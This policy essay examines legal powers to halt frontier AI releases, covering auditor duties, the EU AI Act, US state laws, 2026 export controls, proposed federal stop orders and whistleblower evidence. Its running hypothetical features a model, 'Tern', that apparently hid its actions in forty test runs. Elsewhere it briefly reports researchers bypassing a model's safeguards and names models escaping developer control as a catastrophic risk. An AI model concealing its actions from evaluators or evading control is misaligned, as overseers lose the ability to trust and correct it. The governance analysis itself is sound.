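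Financial auditors can also protect the public from their own past mistakes. If an American auditor learns after publishing its opinion that the accounts were wrong, and the company refuses to tell investors, auditing standards direct the auditor to notify regulators that nobody should rely on the opinion. A listed company that changes auditors must disclose recent disagreements with the former auditor, who then writes a letter stating whether the company described them accurately. By contrast, companies in METR's *Frontier Risk Report* could leave silently.

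The comparison with accountants is limited because they have shared definitions of revenue and debt, while AI evaluators still disagree about how to measure whether a model is trying to deceive them. A duty to report every suspicion would send officials too many ambiguous test results. Evaluators could still have a narrower duty to report only facts they can check, such as a false list of test failures or a broken promise in a published framework.

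### What the law gives AI evaluators

AI evaluators have no equivalent of section 10A, and SB 53 doesn't protect them from retaliation. Aldgate could end Redmire's contract, refuse to work with it again and warn other developers about it.

Before passing SB 53, California's legislature removed two provisions that would have strengthened the position of outside evaluators. An early version of the bill defined employees to include contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers who worked on the most serious risks. Another version, from the summer of 2025, would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030 to check whether they had followed their own safety policies, a check that OpenAI's November programme lacks.

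Another California bill, SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the attorney general license private bodies to certify AI models and given developers of certified models an advantage in lawsuits over injuries. The attorney general could have withdrawn a body's licence if it lost its independence from the industry. That is a useful safeguard, but certifiers would still have had an incentive to be lenient because their customers want legal protection. AB 1405, in its 2025 form, would have created a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. This would have helped the public identify bad auditors more than it would have helped a good auditor in a dispute with a developer.

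In September 2026, Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which includes independent evaluation among its four safety measures. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary, is one page long and, as Reuters points out, doesn't specify how companies should conduct the evaluations. According to ITPro, OpenAI said in November that its four new agreements supported its commitments under the accord. They may well do so, but they fall short of what Altman had promised two months earlier.

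Until legislators pass better rules, an auditor has to get them by contract, and it has the most bargaining power before it starts work. Redmire should have asked for a named director to contact, the right to disclose and dispute redactions, the right to announce and explain a withdrawal, and an explicit exception for reports to public authorities. If a developer refuses that exception, the auditor should think hard about whether to lend the developer its name.

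## When a regulator may overrule a company's approval

California's attorney general now has the engineer's two-page chronology, and Aldgate still plans to release Tern in about a week. A lawyer in his office might read the chronology and conclude that the release would be reckless. Even if she is right, that does not give her the authority to stop it.

A regulator uses the force of the state against someone else's business, unlike an engineer who refuses to do her own work for moral reasons or an auditor that qualifies its own report. He therefore needs a law that gives him the power to do so. If he orders a halt without one, he breaks the law, however dangerous the model is, and a court can cancel the order. Evidence of gross injustice or systematic deception may lead him to use a power he already has, but it can't give him a new one.

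In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman feared that a strike would cut off steel for the army, so he ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that Truman lacked the authority to do this. No statute authorised the seizure, and five years earlier Congress had considered and rejected giving the government such a power. An emergency alone would likewise not give an official the authority to halt an AI model.

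### What the European Commission can order

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, a wide range of powers over general-purpose models. They are listed below from least to most severe.

1. It can demand documents. Article 91 covers the records that the act obliges developers to keep, plus any other information the Commission needs to check compliance. The Commission must state its purpose and set a deadline.
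2. It can inspect the model. Under Article 92 the AI Office may test a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the documents don't settle whether the developer has complied. It may also do so to investigate a *systemic risk*, which roughly means large-scale harm from the most capable models. It can ask for access to the source code.
3. It can require changes. Under Article 93 it can tell a developer to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. The developer can propose its own remedy, which the Commission can then make binding.
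4. It can impose a fine under Article 101 of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €10 billion could owe €300 million, and it could owe that for giving false answers or refusing access as well as for ignoring a required change.
5. It can restrict the model's availability on the market, or have the developer withdraw or recall it, again under Article 93.

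The Commission must hear the developer before fining it, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine. None of these articles requires the harm to be imminent, so the Commission can act early. But it will usually need documents and an evaluation first, so the procedure is poorly suited to emergencies.

Developers must also report some incidents without being asked. According to Kodama and Chen, signatories of the EU's code have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. Companies that decline to sign, as Meta did, may receive more requests for information and access, because the AI Office knows less about how they comply.

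The powers are weaker before a model reaches the market. The act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a developer uses only for research, development or prototyping before selling them, and the strongest remedies in Article 93 concern sale. These remedies would work much better against Tern after its release than against the training run in March.

The Commission has been able to use these enforcement powers only since 2 August 2026, so it is too early to tell how readily it will order a withdrawal. If Aldgate offers Tern in Europe, the Commission could demand the safety case and the logs of the forty runs, but it would struggle to finish an evaluation within a week.

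### What California, New York and Illinois can order

American states' AI laws give regulators less power. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 among measures that mainly require developers to implement and publish safety frameworks. Such a law lets a state hold a company to its own promises, but ordinarily doesn't let an official replace the company's decision with her own.

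Kodama and Chen explain that every three months, large developers normally send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, a developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. But SB 53 sets out no procedure for inspecting a model or suspending a release, and its penalties apply only after a violation.

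New York's law takes effect at the start of 2027. It requires more detailed frameworks than California's and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's 15 days. An earlier version would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That rule would have given the state a direct argument against a particular release, but it was dropped in negotiations with the governor, Kathy Hochul.

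States can ask for much more under their general laws, because a court can order a company to stop an unlawful business practice or a public nuisance. According to thezvi in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, eight states suing OpenAI have asked a court to bar any further testing of advanced models until the company has adequate safeguards. They also want the court to forbid, for now, models capable of *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Such an order would go far beyond the states' frontier laws, although a judge may well grant less or nothing at all.

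California's attorney general could do something similar about Tern. He can demand the launch manager's emails and, if Aldgate has misled the public about following its framework, ask a judge for a temporary restraining order, which keeps things as they are until a hearing. The judge would consider how likely the state is to win and whether waiting would do more harm than stopping. A week is short but might be enough, because the evidence is mostly two emails and a page of the framework. Even a judge who couldn't assess whether Tern is dangerous could see that someone ordered an assistant to hide test results.

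### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The federal government has no statute written for stopping a dangerous model. In June 2026 it stopped two anyway.

On 2 June, Donald Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to submit their most advanced models for government review up to 30 days before release to trusted partners. Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order* explains that taking part was voluntary. Within two weeks, the administration was using compulsion against Anthropic.

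Amazon researchers found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's model Fable 5, which let them use it to find weaknesses in software and show how to exploit them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, about it. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that senior officials then asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and a second model, Mythos 5. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused, arguing that a narrow flaw did not justify cutting off access so broadly. The Commerce Department then imposed export controls on both models.

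The controls applied only to foreign nationals. But Anthropic said it "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026), so it suspended access to both models for everyone worldwide. American rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, and Anthropic could not quickly separate out its own foreign employees either.

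Legal objections came quickly. Legion LegalTech, a legal technology firm with developers in Canada, sued the government and called the harm to those developers "immediate, irreparable, and existential". Four members of the House, from both parties, asked Commerce for the legal basis of the controls. They had good reason to ask, because a customer who uses a model over the internet receives its answers but never its weights, and it is debatable whether that is an export. Congressman Ted Lieu later called the episode an awkward use of an export law, Mandiner reported in *Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött* (2026).

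Export controls are also hard to challenge in court. Congress exempted most decisions under the main export-control statute from the ordinary law on challenging federal agencies so that presidents could react quickly to foreign threats. That makes some sense for missile parts, but when officials use the same statute to regulate a commercial product, the company loses protections it would have under nearly any safety law.

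Negotiations ended the controls. White House officials at first told WIRED that Anthropic must guarantee that nobody could bypass the safeguards on any of its frontier models, which security experts said might be impossible. On 26 June Commerce let roughly 100 vetted companies, federal agencies and national laboratories use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it fully lifted the controls. Anthropic had blocked the technique Amazon found. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, warned that his department "reserves the right to reevaluate". According to The News' *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, access stopped on 12 June and returned 19 days later, on 1 July.

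The government may have been right to worry about Fable 5, but it had no published standard that Anthropic could meet or contest. Dean Ball, who was the main author of the administration's AI plan and was about to join OpenAI, complained that the approval requirements "change constantly and are always a secret, even to the administration itself".

Officials didn't always need an order to restrict a release. Lau and colleagues report that in late June, at the White House's request, OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models to organisations the White House had vetted. A company can challenge an order, but after agreeing to a request it has almost nothing to challenge.

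### Three proposals for a stop order

By the start of December 2026, Congress had passed none of the main proposals for a proper stop order. The proposals differ mostly in who decides and how much that person has to prove.

The U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sponsored by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would let the commerce secretary issue a stop order first and defend it later. The sponsors' June draft relied on private audits and gave no federal agency a veto over a release, as IAPP's *A view from DC* pointed out. The stop order appeared seven weeks later, after the export controls and the attack on Hugging Face.

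Under the bill, the secretary could suspend or restrict the training, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. He would begin with a provisional order, which would require only a preliminary determination and last up to 45 days. Unless the danger was too urgent, he would first have to give the developer a chance to respond and fix the problem. The developer would have ten days after receiving the order to request a hearing. The secretary would have to decide within 30 days of that request and show that "adequate evidence" supports the order.

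To continue the halt, the secretary would have to issue a final order with written findings. The order would last 90 days, and he could renew it if he made a new finding on the facts at that time. It would also cover modified copies of Tern and, normally, later models trained largely on Tern's outputs, so a developer couldn't avoid it by fine-tuning and renaming the model. Breaking the order could cost $10 million a day, and doing so wilfully could lead to ten years in prison.

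The June controls exposed a problem with ordering a company to restrict a model, which is that the company must be able to do it. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, addresses this. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The homeland security secretary would decide when to use that ability, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to *House AI kill switch bill unveiled OpenAI hack raises alarms*, from Lieu's office. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the bill as letting the secretary order a shutdown when a system causes certain catastrophic incidents.

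On 16 October, Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing lawmakers a draft bill, and Anthropic confirmed it. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes the bill's threshold as similar to SB 53's, at more than 50 victims or $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. The commerce secretary would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to stop the model.

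According to Wiblin, the secretary would have to explain specifically how and when the model could cause the catastrophe, and show that no milder measure would work. The judge would decide the case from scratch, without deferring to the secretary's expertise. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, quoted in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, adds that under the draft, the judge must weigh the harm to the developer but is not instructed to weigh the harm of leaving the model running.

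| | FRONTIER Act, July text | Anthropic's draft, October |
|---|---|---|
| Who orders the halt | Commerce secretary | Federal judge, at the commerce secretary's request |
| What the secretary must show | A written finding, with adequate evidence if the developer asks for a hearing | Imminent risk, how and when the harm could happen, and no milder remedy |
| What the judge does | Cancels a final order only if it is unreasonable or unlawful | Decides the whole case afresh |
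| How long an order lasts | Up to 45 days, then 90 at a time | 45 days at a time |
| Orders needed for 180 days | Three | Four |

Suppose a developer needs 180 days to rebuild the monitoring that failed. Under Anthropic's draft, each order would last 45 days, so the government would have to win the original order and then prove its whole case three more times. Under the FRONTIER Act, a 45-day provisional order and a 90-day final order would cover the first 135 days, and one renewal would cover the remaining 45.

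Each hearing is another chance for the government to lose. If it had an 80 per cent chance of winning each time and the results were independent, it would win all four only 41 per cent of the time. The true figure would be higher because the results wouldn't be independent, since a judge who accepted the evidence in March would probably accept the same evidence in May. The secretary's staff would also have to start preparing the next case almost as soon as they won the last one.

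Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the draft in a statement quoted by thezvi. He compared the procedure to how courts handle urgent chemical or workplace dangers. He argued that the power to halt a model is substantial and that the law should guard against its abuse, but accepted that too strict a standard would make it useless in an emergency. He also noted that the draft would let a court halt internal use as well as a public release. Even thezvi, who found the bill unacceptable, called this a big improvement on earlier rules.

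Cimino said that the draft would leave export controls and the government's other national security powers in place. Yet CNA reports that it would prohibit any other federal department, agency or officer from suspending a model. Perhaps the prohibition covers only suspensions that officials justify by catastrophic risk. If so, officials who couldn't meet the draft's demanding standard might go back to the tool they used in June. The FRONTIER Act has a similar weakness. It makes the emergency order the only federal way to limit a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, but an official could avoid that rule by claiming a different ground.

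### A one in ten chance within a year

Wiblin thinks it is unclear whether a credible 10 per cent chance of human extinction next year would be enough for an order under Anthropic's draft, because the risk might not count as "present or impending", the draft's phrase. The FRONTIER Act uses the same phrase to define an imminent catastrophic risk, so the question applies there too.

A smaller disaster raises the same difficulty. Suppose evaluators respected by Aldgate's scientists estimate a 10% chance that Tern will escape control within a year and kill more than 50 people.

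The FRONTIER Act's wording favours the government more than it first appears to. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" of such harm, and an imminent one as a catastrophic risk that is present or impending. So the risk has to exist now, but the deaths may come later. In *Meghrig v. KFC Western*, a 1996 case about contaminated land, the Supreme Court interpreted a similar phrase to mean that a threat can be imminent even if people don't feel its effects until later.

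Aldgate's lawyers would reply that every foreseeable risk is present in that sense, so Congress must have meant something more by "imminent". That is a respectable argument, and since 2024 federal judges have interpreted unclear statutes without deferring to the agency. But if the judge accepted the secretary's reading, the only remaining question would be whether the secretary's conclusion was reasonable on the evidence. A well-supported estimate of one in ten would probably meet that standard.

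The same estimate would be harder to use under Anthropic's draft, even though the draft uses the same phrase. The secretary would have to explain when the catastrophe could happen, which honest evaluators usually can't do. Short orders add to the problem, because a 10 per cent risk spread evenly over a year is only about 1.3 per cent during any one 45-day order. A judge weighing that figure against the certain loss of a product's revenue could easily refuse every order, even though the yearly risk was still 10 per cent.

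The government would have to prove only that the one in ten chance of a catastrophe is real, which is easier than proving that a catastrophe is more likely than not. A developer's lawyers will have a strong incentive to confuse the two, so a good statute would state what probability of what harm is enough to overrule the company's approval.

As Crowell & Moring describes it, the AI Kill Switch Act would not help a regulator until a catastrophic incident had occurred. The estimate would give a regulator the strongest grounds to intervene under the EU's act, at least once Tern was on the market. That act defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity, and Article 93 does not require the harm to be imminent.

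### What federal law would take from the states

Under the American doctrine of *preemption*, a federal statute can override state law. This matters here because a state court might halt a model when the federal government will not.

The administration has tried to weaken state AI laws without waiting for Congress. A December 2025 executive order directed the Commerce Department to withhold some federal broadband money to discourage these laws, but that attempt stalled in the courts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, describes a more effective challenge, a lawsuit that Elon Musk's company xAI filed against Colorado in April over the state's AI Act. Two weeks later the Justice Department joined on xAI's side, and the state's attorney general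 agreed the same day to pause enforcement. A court then blocked the law, and Colorado's legislators moved to replace it with a narrower one.

The FRONTIER Act would bar state rules about risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. The bar is aimed at laws like those of California, New York and Illinois, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office. But the bill would preserve general laws that don't single out AI developers, so lawsuits over deception or public nuisance could continue. The clause that makes the commerce secretary's order exclusive binds only federal officials. A state law that let a court halt a model would therefore seem to survive, although a developer would surely argue that the federal procedure displaces it.

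Anthropic's draft appears to go further. Wiblin found that its list of powers states would lose includes the power to halt a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, whether by statute, court decree or other action. As written, the clause would have no effect because it isn't connected to the part that overrides state law, but Wiblin reasonably doubts that anyone drafted it for no purpose.

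The draft is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement in June, noted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*, that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate". Cimino replied that the company has accepted preemption only in exchange for a strong federal standard, and that some members of Congress won't vote for a bill without preemption. He promised to rewrite the section so that states keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's capacity to shut down a model. Wiblin observed that he still hadn't promised states the power to order the shutdown.

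The politics have since shifted in the states' favour. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November and a vote on a combined package in December. After Democrats won both chambers, Trahan began reworking the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, write that her new version would override only state laws less strict than the federal one. It would also require more disclosure about recursive self-improvement.

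Developers fairly object to leaving everything to the states, because a judge in one state could stop a model that the whole country uses, and state attorneys general are elected politicians who like publicity. Wiblin suggests letting attorneys general petition the same federal court as the commerce secretary. That seems a good compromise, because one court would apply a single standard, and a reluctant secretary could no longer keep a case from reaching it.

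### An order that comes too late, and one that punishes an enemy

Regulators sometimes have the power to stop something dangerous but wait too long to use it. In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, killing 189 people. The Federal Aviation Administration then estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about fifteen more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. A second crash, in Ethiopia, killed 157 people the following March, and the agency grounded the fleet three days later, without needing a judge's permission. Officials who hesitate that long when they can act alone will probably hesitate longer when they must first build a case that skilled lawyers will attack.

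Delay is more dangerous with AI, because someone can copy published weights in minutes and nobody can recall them. For this reason, thezvi argues that the government should take a dangerous model down first and argue about it afterwards. He adds that the workplace-safety law Cimino mentioned lets a judge act before hearing from the employer. American mine-safety law goes further by letting an inspector who finds an imminent danger order miners out at once, and the company can contest the order later.

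The fear of political abuse is just as well founded, and Anthropic has more reason for it than most companies. After it refused to let the Pentagon use its model Claude for autonomous lethal warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, the government labelled it a supply chain risk to national security, and Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology. Anthropic argued that these measures were retaliation for its public criticism. In March 2026 a federal judge blocked them and found them likely unlawful, according to Faegre Drinker's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence and Other Developments*. Charlie Bullock of LawAI thinks Anthropic's draft is weaker than the FRONTIER Act, but he concedes, in comments collected by thezvi, that the strongest powers in the House bill are also the easiest for a hostile president to misuse.

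Under the House bill, no court could review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, unless the developer claimed that the law, or the secretary's authority under it, was unconstitutional. A developer that believed the secretary was punishing it for criticism might have to wait up to 45 days for a judge to review the order. The controls imposed in June lasted less than half that long. An official who wanted to spoil a rival's launch or extract a concession could issue an order and let it lapse without defending it in court.

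Both fears can be addressed together. The secretary could have the power to halt a model at once, provided that a judge reviewed the order within about a week and the government published its reasons. An innocent company would lose several days of sales, but that is acceptable when the harm from waiting may be irreversible. Moving the power further from the president might also help. Lau and colleagues report that the administration considered an independent regulator modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded body that polices American stockbrokers, though a regulator that close to the industry could be slow to act against its own members.

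Most proposals give much more detail about when an official may act than about what happens if he doesn't. Under the FRONTIER Act, an evaluator who finds an imminent catastrophic risk at one of the largest developers must tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours, but the secretary has no deadline to respond. He could leave the warning unread until the model was on sale. If he had to reply in writing within two days and give his reasons, the decision would still be his, and Congress could later see what he knew when he made it.

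## Judging an override afterwards and drafting a rule for the next one

Suppose the attorney general's office has not acted by the evening before Tern's release, and the engineer revokes the credentials the launch team needs. She immediately emails the head of safety and the board's committee to tell them what she has done. Aldgate restores the credentials the next afternoon, the launch slips by two days, and the general counsel asks an outside lawyer whether the company should dismiss her.

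The problem is that she blocked the release, when Aldgate had reserved that decision for other people. Her report to the attorney general is not a problem, because the law probably protects it.

### What she knew that evening

Some weeks later, staff repeat the forty runs with repaired test software. Her colleagues will probably admire her if Tern hides its actions again, and will call her reckless if it doesn't. But she did the same thing on the same evidence either way, so the lawyer should reach the same verdict.

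It is hard to judge an override afterwards without being influenced by its outcome. In 1995 Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski published an experiment about whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. Of the participants who had to decide in advance, 24 per cent thought the city should take the precaution. Other participants also learned that a flood had then happened, and 57 per cent of them found the city negligent for not taking it.

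The lawyer can reduce this bias by collecting what the engineer had read by that evening and writing down an assessment of it before looking at the new test results. The file should also include anything the engineer could easily have found out. If a colleague had told her that the test software was faulty and she never asked him why he thought so, her failure to ask counts against her even if he was wrong.

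Aldgate has to accept the same limit. In *McKennon v. Nashville Banner* (1995), the US Supreme Court held that an employer can't defend an unlawful dismissal with misconduct it discovered only afterwards, although the discovery can reduce what it owes the employee.

### A sound belief and an excessive step

The engineer had good reason to believe that the launch manager had deceived the people who approved Tern. She had his email and his false assurance, and the committee had ignored both for more than two weeks. But her belief doesn't justify every action she could have taken in response.

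The lawyer should ask whether a smaller step would have been enough. Reviewers can always think of one more email she might have sent, so a smaller step should count only if it had a real chance of reaching someone with the power to act before the harm became hard to undo. She could have phoned the head of safety that evening and asked him to declare that the approval had lapsed. Even if he had refused, Aldgate could have withdrawn Tern after the launch, so blocking it was probably excessive. Blocking it would be much easier to defend if Aldgate had been about to publish Tern's weights.

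How she did it counts in her favour. She told the right people at once, damaged nothing, and left them free to decide again the next day. If she had hidden what she did or deleted the launch files, she would have taken the decision away from them for good. A written warning seems fair and dismissal excessive.

### Signs of a bad override and of a pretext for punishment

The lawyer also has to consider whether the engineer acted for bad reasons and whether Aldgate is using the credentials as an excuse to get rid of someone who embarrassed it.

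| Sign | Why it is suspicious | What might explain it |
|---|---|---|
| She had a personal motive | She may have wanted to hurt the launch manager or help a rival | Someone with a grudge can still find real evidence |
| She disclosed too much | Recipients got secrets they didn't need | She had no time to separate the files |
| She skipped steps | She may have wanted a confrontation | The step was too slow, or the person was implicated |
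| The company's reasons keep changing | The first reason may have been false | Its investigation found something new |
| It puts nothing in writing | It may want to avoid committing itself | It is protecting a witness for a few days |
| It enforces the rule unequally | It may be punishing her for her report | Other people's breaches were less serious |

No single sign is enough to settle whether an override was justified. For example, one of the researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October complained of receiving nothing in writing, but that doesn't prove the company had no good reason. In *Reeves v. Sanderson Plumbing Products* (2000), the Supreme Court allowed juries to infer an unlawful motive from an employer's false explanation but did not require them to.

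Unequal enforcement is often the easiest sign to check, because the evidence is in the company's files. Suppose a salesman locked the launch team out last year to win an argument about prices, and Aldgate only told him not to do it again. The company would need a very good explanation for dismissing the engineer.

Employees can also mistake bad luck for punishment. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates the country's nuclear power plants, studied reprisals against its own staff. The study, included in the NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018), gives the example of an employee who thinks managers cancelled her training because of her objections when they had an unrelated reason. It treats such perceptions as seriously as actual reprisals, because colleagues who hear the story may decide to keep quiet. That approach makes sense for managers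 trying to improve morale, but an employee's perception of reprisal is no basis for finding a particular manager guilty.

### Who exposes corporate fraud, and what it costs them

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud*, started with 2,171 American shareholder lawsuits from 1996 to 2004. They kept only domestic companies with at least $750 million in assets and removed weak cases, which left 216 alleged frauds. For each one, they read about 800 news articles to find out who first exposed it. They set aside the cases that came out through the companies' own governance, leaving 152.

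Employees exposed 17 per cent of these, more than any other group. Journalists and industry regulators exposed 13 per cent each, auditors about 10 per cent and the SEC 7 per cent. Employees exposed more partly because they came across the evidence in their ordinary work, while outsiders had to look for it.

In 37 per cent of the 27 employee cases, the whistleblower stayed anonymous. Of those who gave their names, 82 per cent (about 14 of 17) alleged that their employers had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their jobs for speaking up. Some may have spoken up because they were already angry about losing their jobs, since 29 per cent of the named cases also involved a wrongful dismissal suit. On the other hand, the sample leaves out everyone who kept quiet because they expected worse treatment.

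Auditors who exposed a fraud suffered too. Half of them lost the client, compared with 14 to 15 per cent of auditors whose client's fraud came to light in some other way. Redmire should expect a similar risk of losing Aldgate as a client.

The study also suggests that an accuser's personal motive is weak evidence that the accusation is false. People who expose fraud against the US government can collect 15 to 30 per cent of the money it recovers, and such fraud is especially common in healthcare. Employees exposed 41 per cent of the healthcare frauds but only 14 per cent of those in other industries, and healthcare did not have a higher share of frivolous suits.

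After an auditing standard of October 2002 gave auditors more responsibility for detecting fraud, their share of detections rose from 6 to 24 per cent. Dyck and colleagues found no sign that the new legal protections for whistleblowing employees had any effect. So much else changed after the Enron scandal that we can't be sure why, but the contrast is a reason to doubt that a promise of protection will have much effect by itself.

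The finding about who learns of a problem first should apply well to AI, because Aldgate's engineer also found the forty runs while doing her job. The percentages apply badly because they are based on lawsuits, which investors file when a fraud comes out and the share price falls. If a company releases a dangerous model that happens to cause no harm, researchers have no lawsuit to count.

### When more complaints are a good sign

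*Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) examined nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed American companies. Companies with more reports had fewer government fines and major lawsuits, and paid less in them. Executives might therefore be wrong to conclude from a rising number of reports that their company is getting worse.

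The professors summarised an earlier version of their paper in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018). In that version, a company whose use of its reporting system was one standard deviation higher had 3.9 per cent fewer pending lawsuits the next year. Over three years, it had 6.9 per cent fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4 per cent lower settlements. They found no evidence that these companies' employees made more reports to regulators.

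A well-run company might both encourage complaints and give people fewer reasons to sue, so this doesn't prove that the reports prevented the lawsuits. The data came from NAVEX, which sells reporting systems. More than half of the reports concerned personnel matters such as harassment, and only 8.1 per cent concerned workplace safety. Hotline staff who handle harassment complaints well could still mishandle forty ambiguous log entries.

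NAVEX's *Throw Out Your Assumptions About Whistleblowing* describes research in which second-hand reports were credible and more likely than first-hand ones to help prevent lawsuits and fines. NAVEX benefits when companies take more reports seriously, but the finding is plausible because people who hear about a problem from a colleague may be less emotional about it. So Aldgate shouldn't reject a report just because the person who made it never saw the logs.

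### Nuclear regulators and oil rigs

The NRC's procedures for internal disagreement are closer to Aldgate's problem, since they deal with experts who disagree about safety. Staff can refuse to endorse a draft. Once the agency has settled its position, they can file a *differing professional opinion*, which the NRC says covers technical, legal and policy issues.

Under the NRC's (2023) directive for this procedure, employees should first talk to their supervisors. If that fails, the agency consults the employee in setting up a panel of knowledgeable staff. A senior official decides after reading the panel's report, and the employee can appeal. Contractors can also use the procedure, and an employee who wants to stay anonymous can ask a manager to file for her. Once the decision is final, the employee must carry out the work assigned under it, even if she still disagrees. That requirement is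 reasonable for most technical disputes, but too strict when she believes the work will kill people.

By 2014 staff had filed 28 of these opinions in about ten years. The NRC (2014) found it encouraging that only 15 per cent of employees would be unwilling to use the procedure. But Government Executive (2014) reported that 75 per cent of participants in a survey about objecting to drafts said they received poor performance reviews afterwards. According to Utility Dive, every respondent in a 2016 survey of people who had filed differing opinions felt excluded from work and passed over for promotion. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* reports that in 2015 only 68 per cent of all staff felt they could raise any concern without fear of retaliation.

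The advocacy group is right to call these numbers unacceptable for a safety regulator, though its title overstates the evidence. The NRC's own study concluded that the data did not establish that reprisals were pervasive. The surveys of people who had objected were small, and unhappy people may have been more willing to respond. Still, the agency had a written policy against reprisals, and many of the employees it was meant to reassure did not believe it.

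The procedure's other weakness is that it is slow. The NRC aims to decide within 135 business days and to settle any appeal within another 77, about ten months in total. It has a faster route for simple disputes, and senior officials must act on urgent dangers. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025) still recommended quicker decisions, more ways to settle disagreements without escalation, and responses that match how much the issue matters for safety. Aldgate would have released Tern long before such a panel reported.

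Since 2013, US federal rules have required offshore oil companies to give everyone on a platform stop-work authority, the power to halt work that poses an imminent risk of death, serious injury or major environmental damage. Everyone must comply at once. A designated person later decides whether work can resume and records the decision in writing.

Stop-work authority works best when people can see the danger. Workers on the Deepwater Horizon had the right to stop a job in April 2010, but when a pressure test gave an alarming result, the crew accepted a colleague's mistaken explanation and carried on. Eleven people died in the explosion that night. Aldgate's staff could make the same mistake by blaming the forty runs on faulty software without checking. Stop-work authority therefore suits a live training run with an unexplained alert better than a dispute over whether a model is fit for release.

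### How often a worried expert is right

An invented example shows why Aldgate should make it easier to report a concern than to block a release. Suppose the company faces 1,000 disputed decisions, of which 20 would cause grave harm. An employee recognises 80 per cent of the grave ones and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others. She raises 16 correct alarms and 49 false ones, so only about 25 per cent of her alarms are right. Even a careful employee can raise this many false alarms, because there are 49 other decisions for every grave one.

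Now an independent reviewer examines each alarm and confirms 80 per cent of the correct ones and 10 per cent of the false ones. The first two rows of the table show the result, and the other rows show it under different assumptions about the reviewer.

| Who judges | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share correct | Grave decisions missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One employee | 16 | 49 | 25% | 4 |
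| With an independent reviewer | 12.8 | 4.9 | 72% | 7.2 |
| Same reviewer, but half the false alarms also fool her | 12.8 | 27 | 32% | 7.2 |
| Reviewer who favours the company | 4.8 | 1 | 83% | 15.2 |
| Reviewer who confirms when in doubt | 15.2 | 14.7 | 51% | 4.8 |

The improvement to 72 per cent depends on the reviewer making different mistakes from the employee. If faulty test software causes half of the false alarms and the reviewer trusts the same software, only about a third of the confirmed alarms are right. In Tern's case, Redmire found the forty runs independently of the engineer, but both read the same logs, so their agreement is weak evidence that Tern hid its actions. Someone needs to repeat the runs on repaired software.

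Bias towards the company is harder to notice. In the table, the reviewer with this bias confirms only 30 per cent of the correct alarms and 2 per cent of the false ones. The alarms she confirms are correct more often than any other reviewer's, but she lets through 15 of the 20 grave decisions. Aldgate therefore can't judge its reviewers by the share of their confirmed alarms that turn out to be correct.

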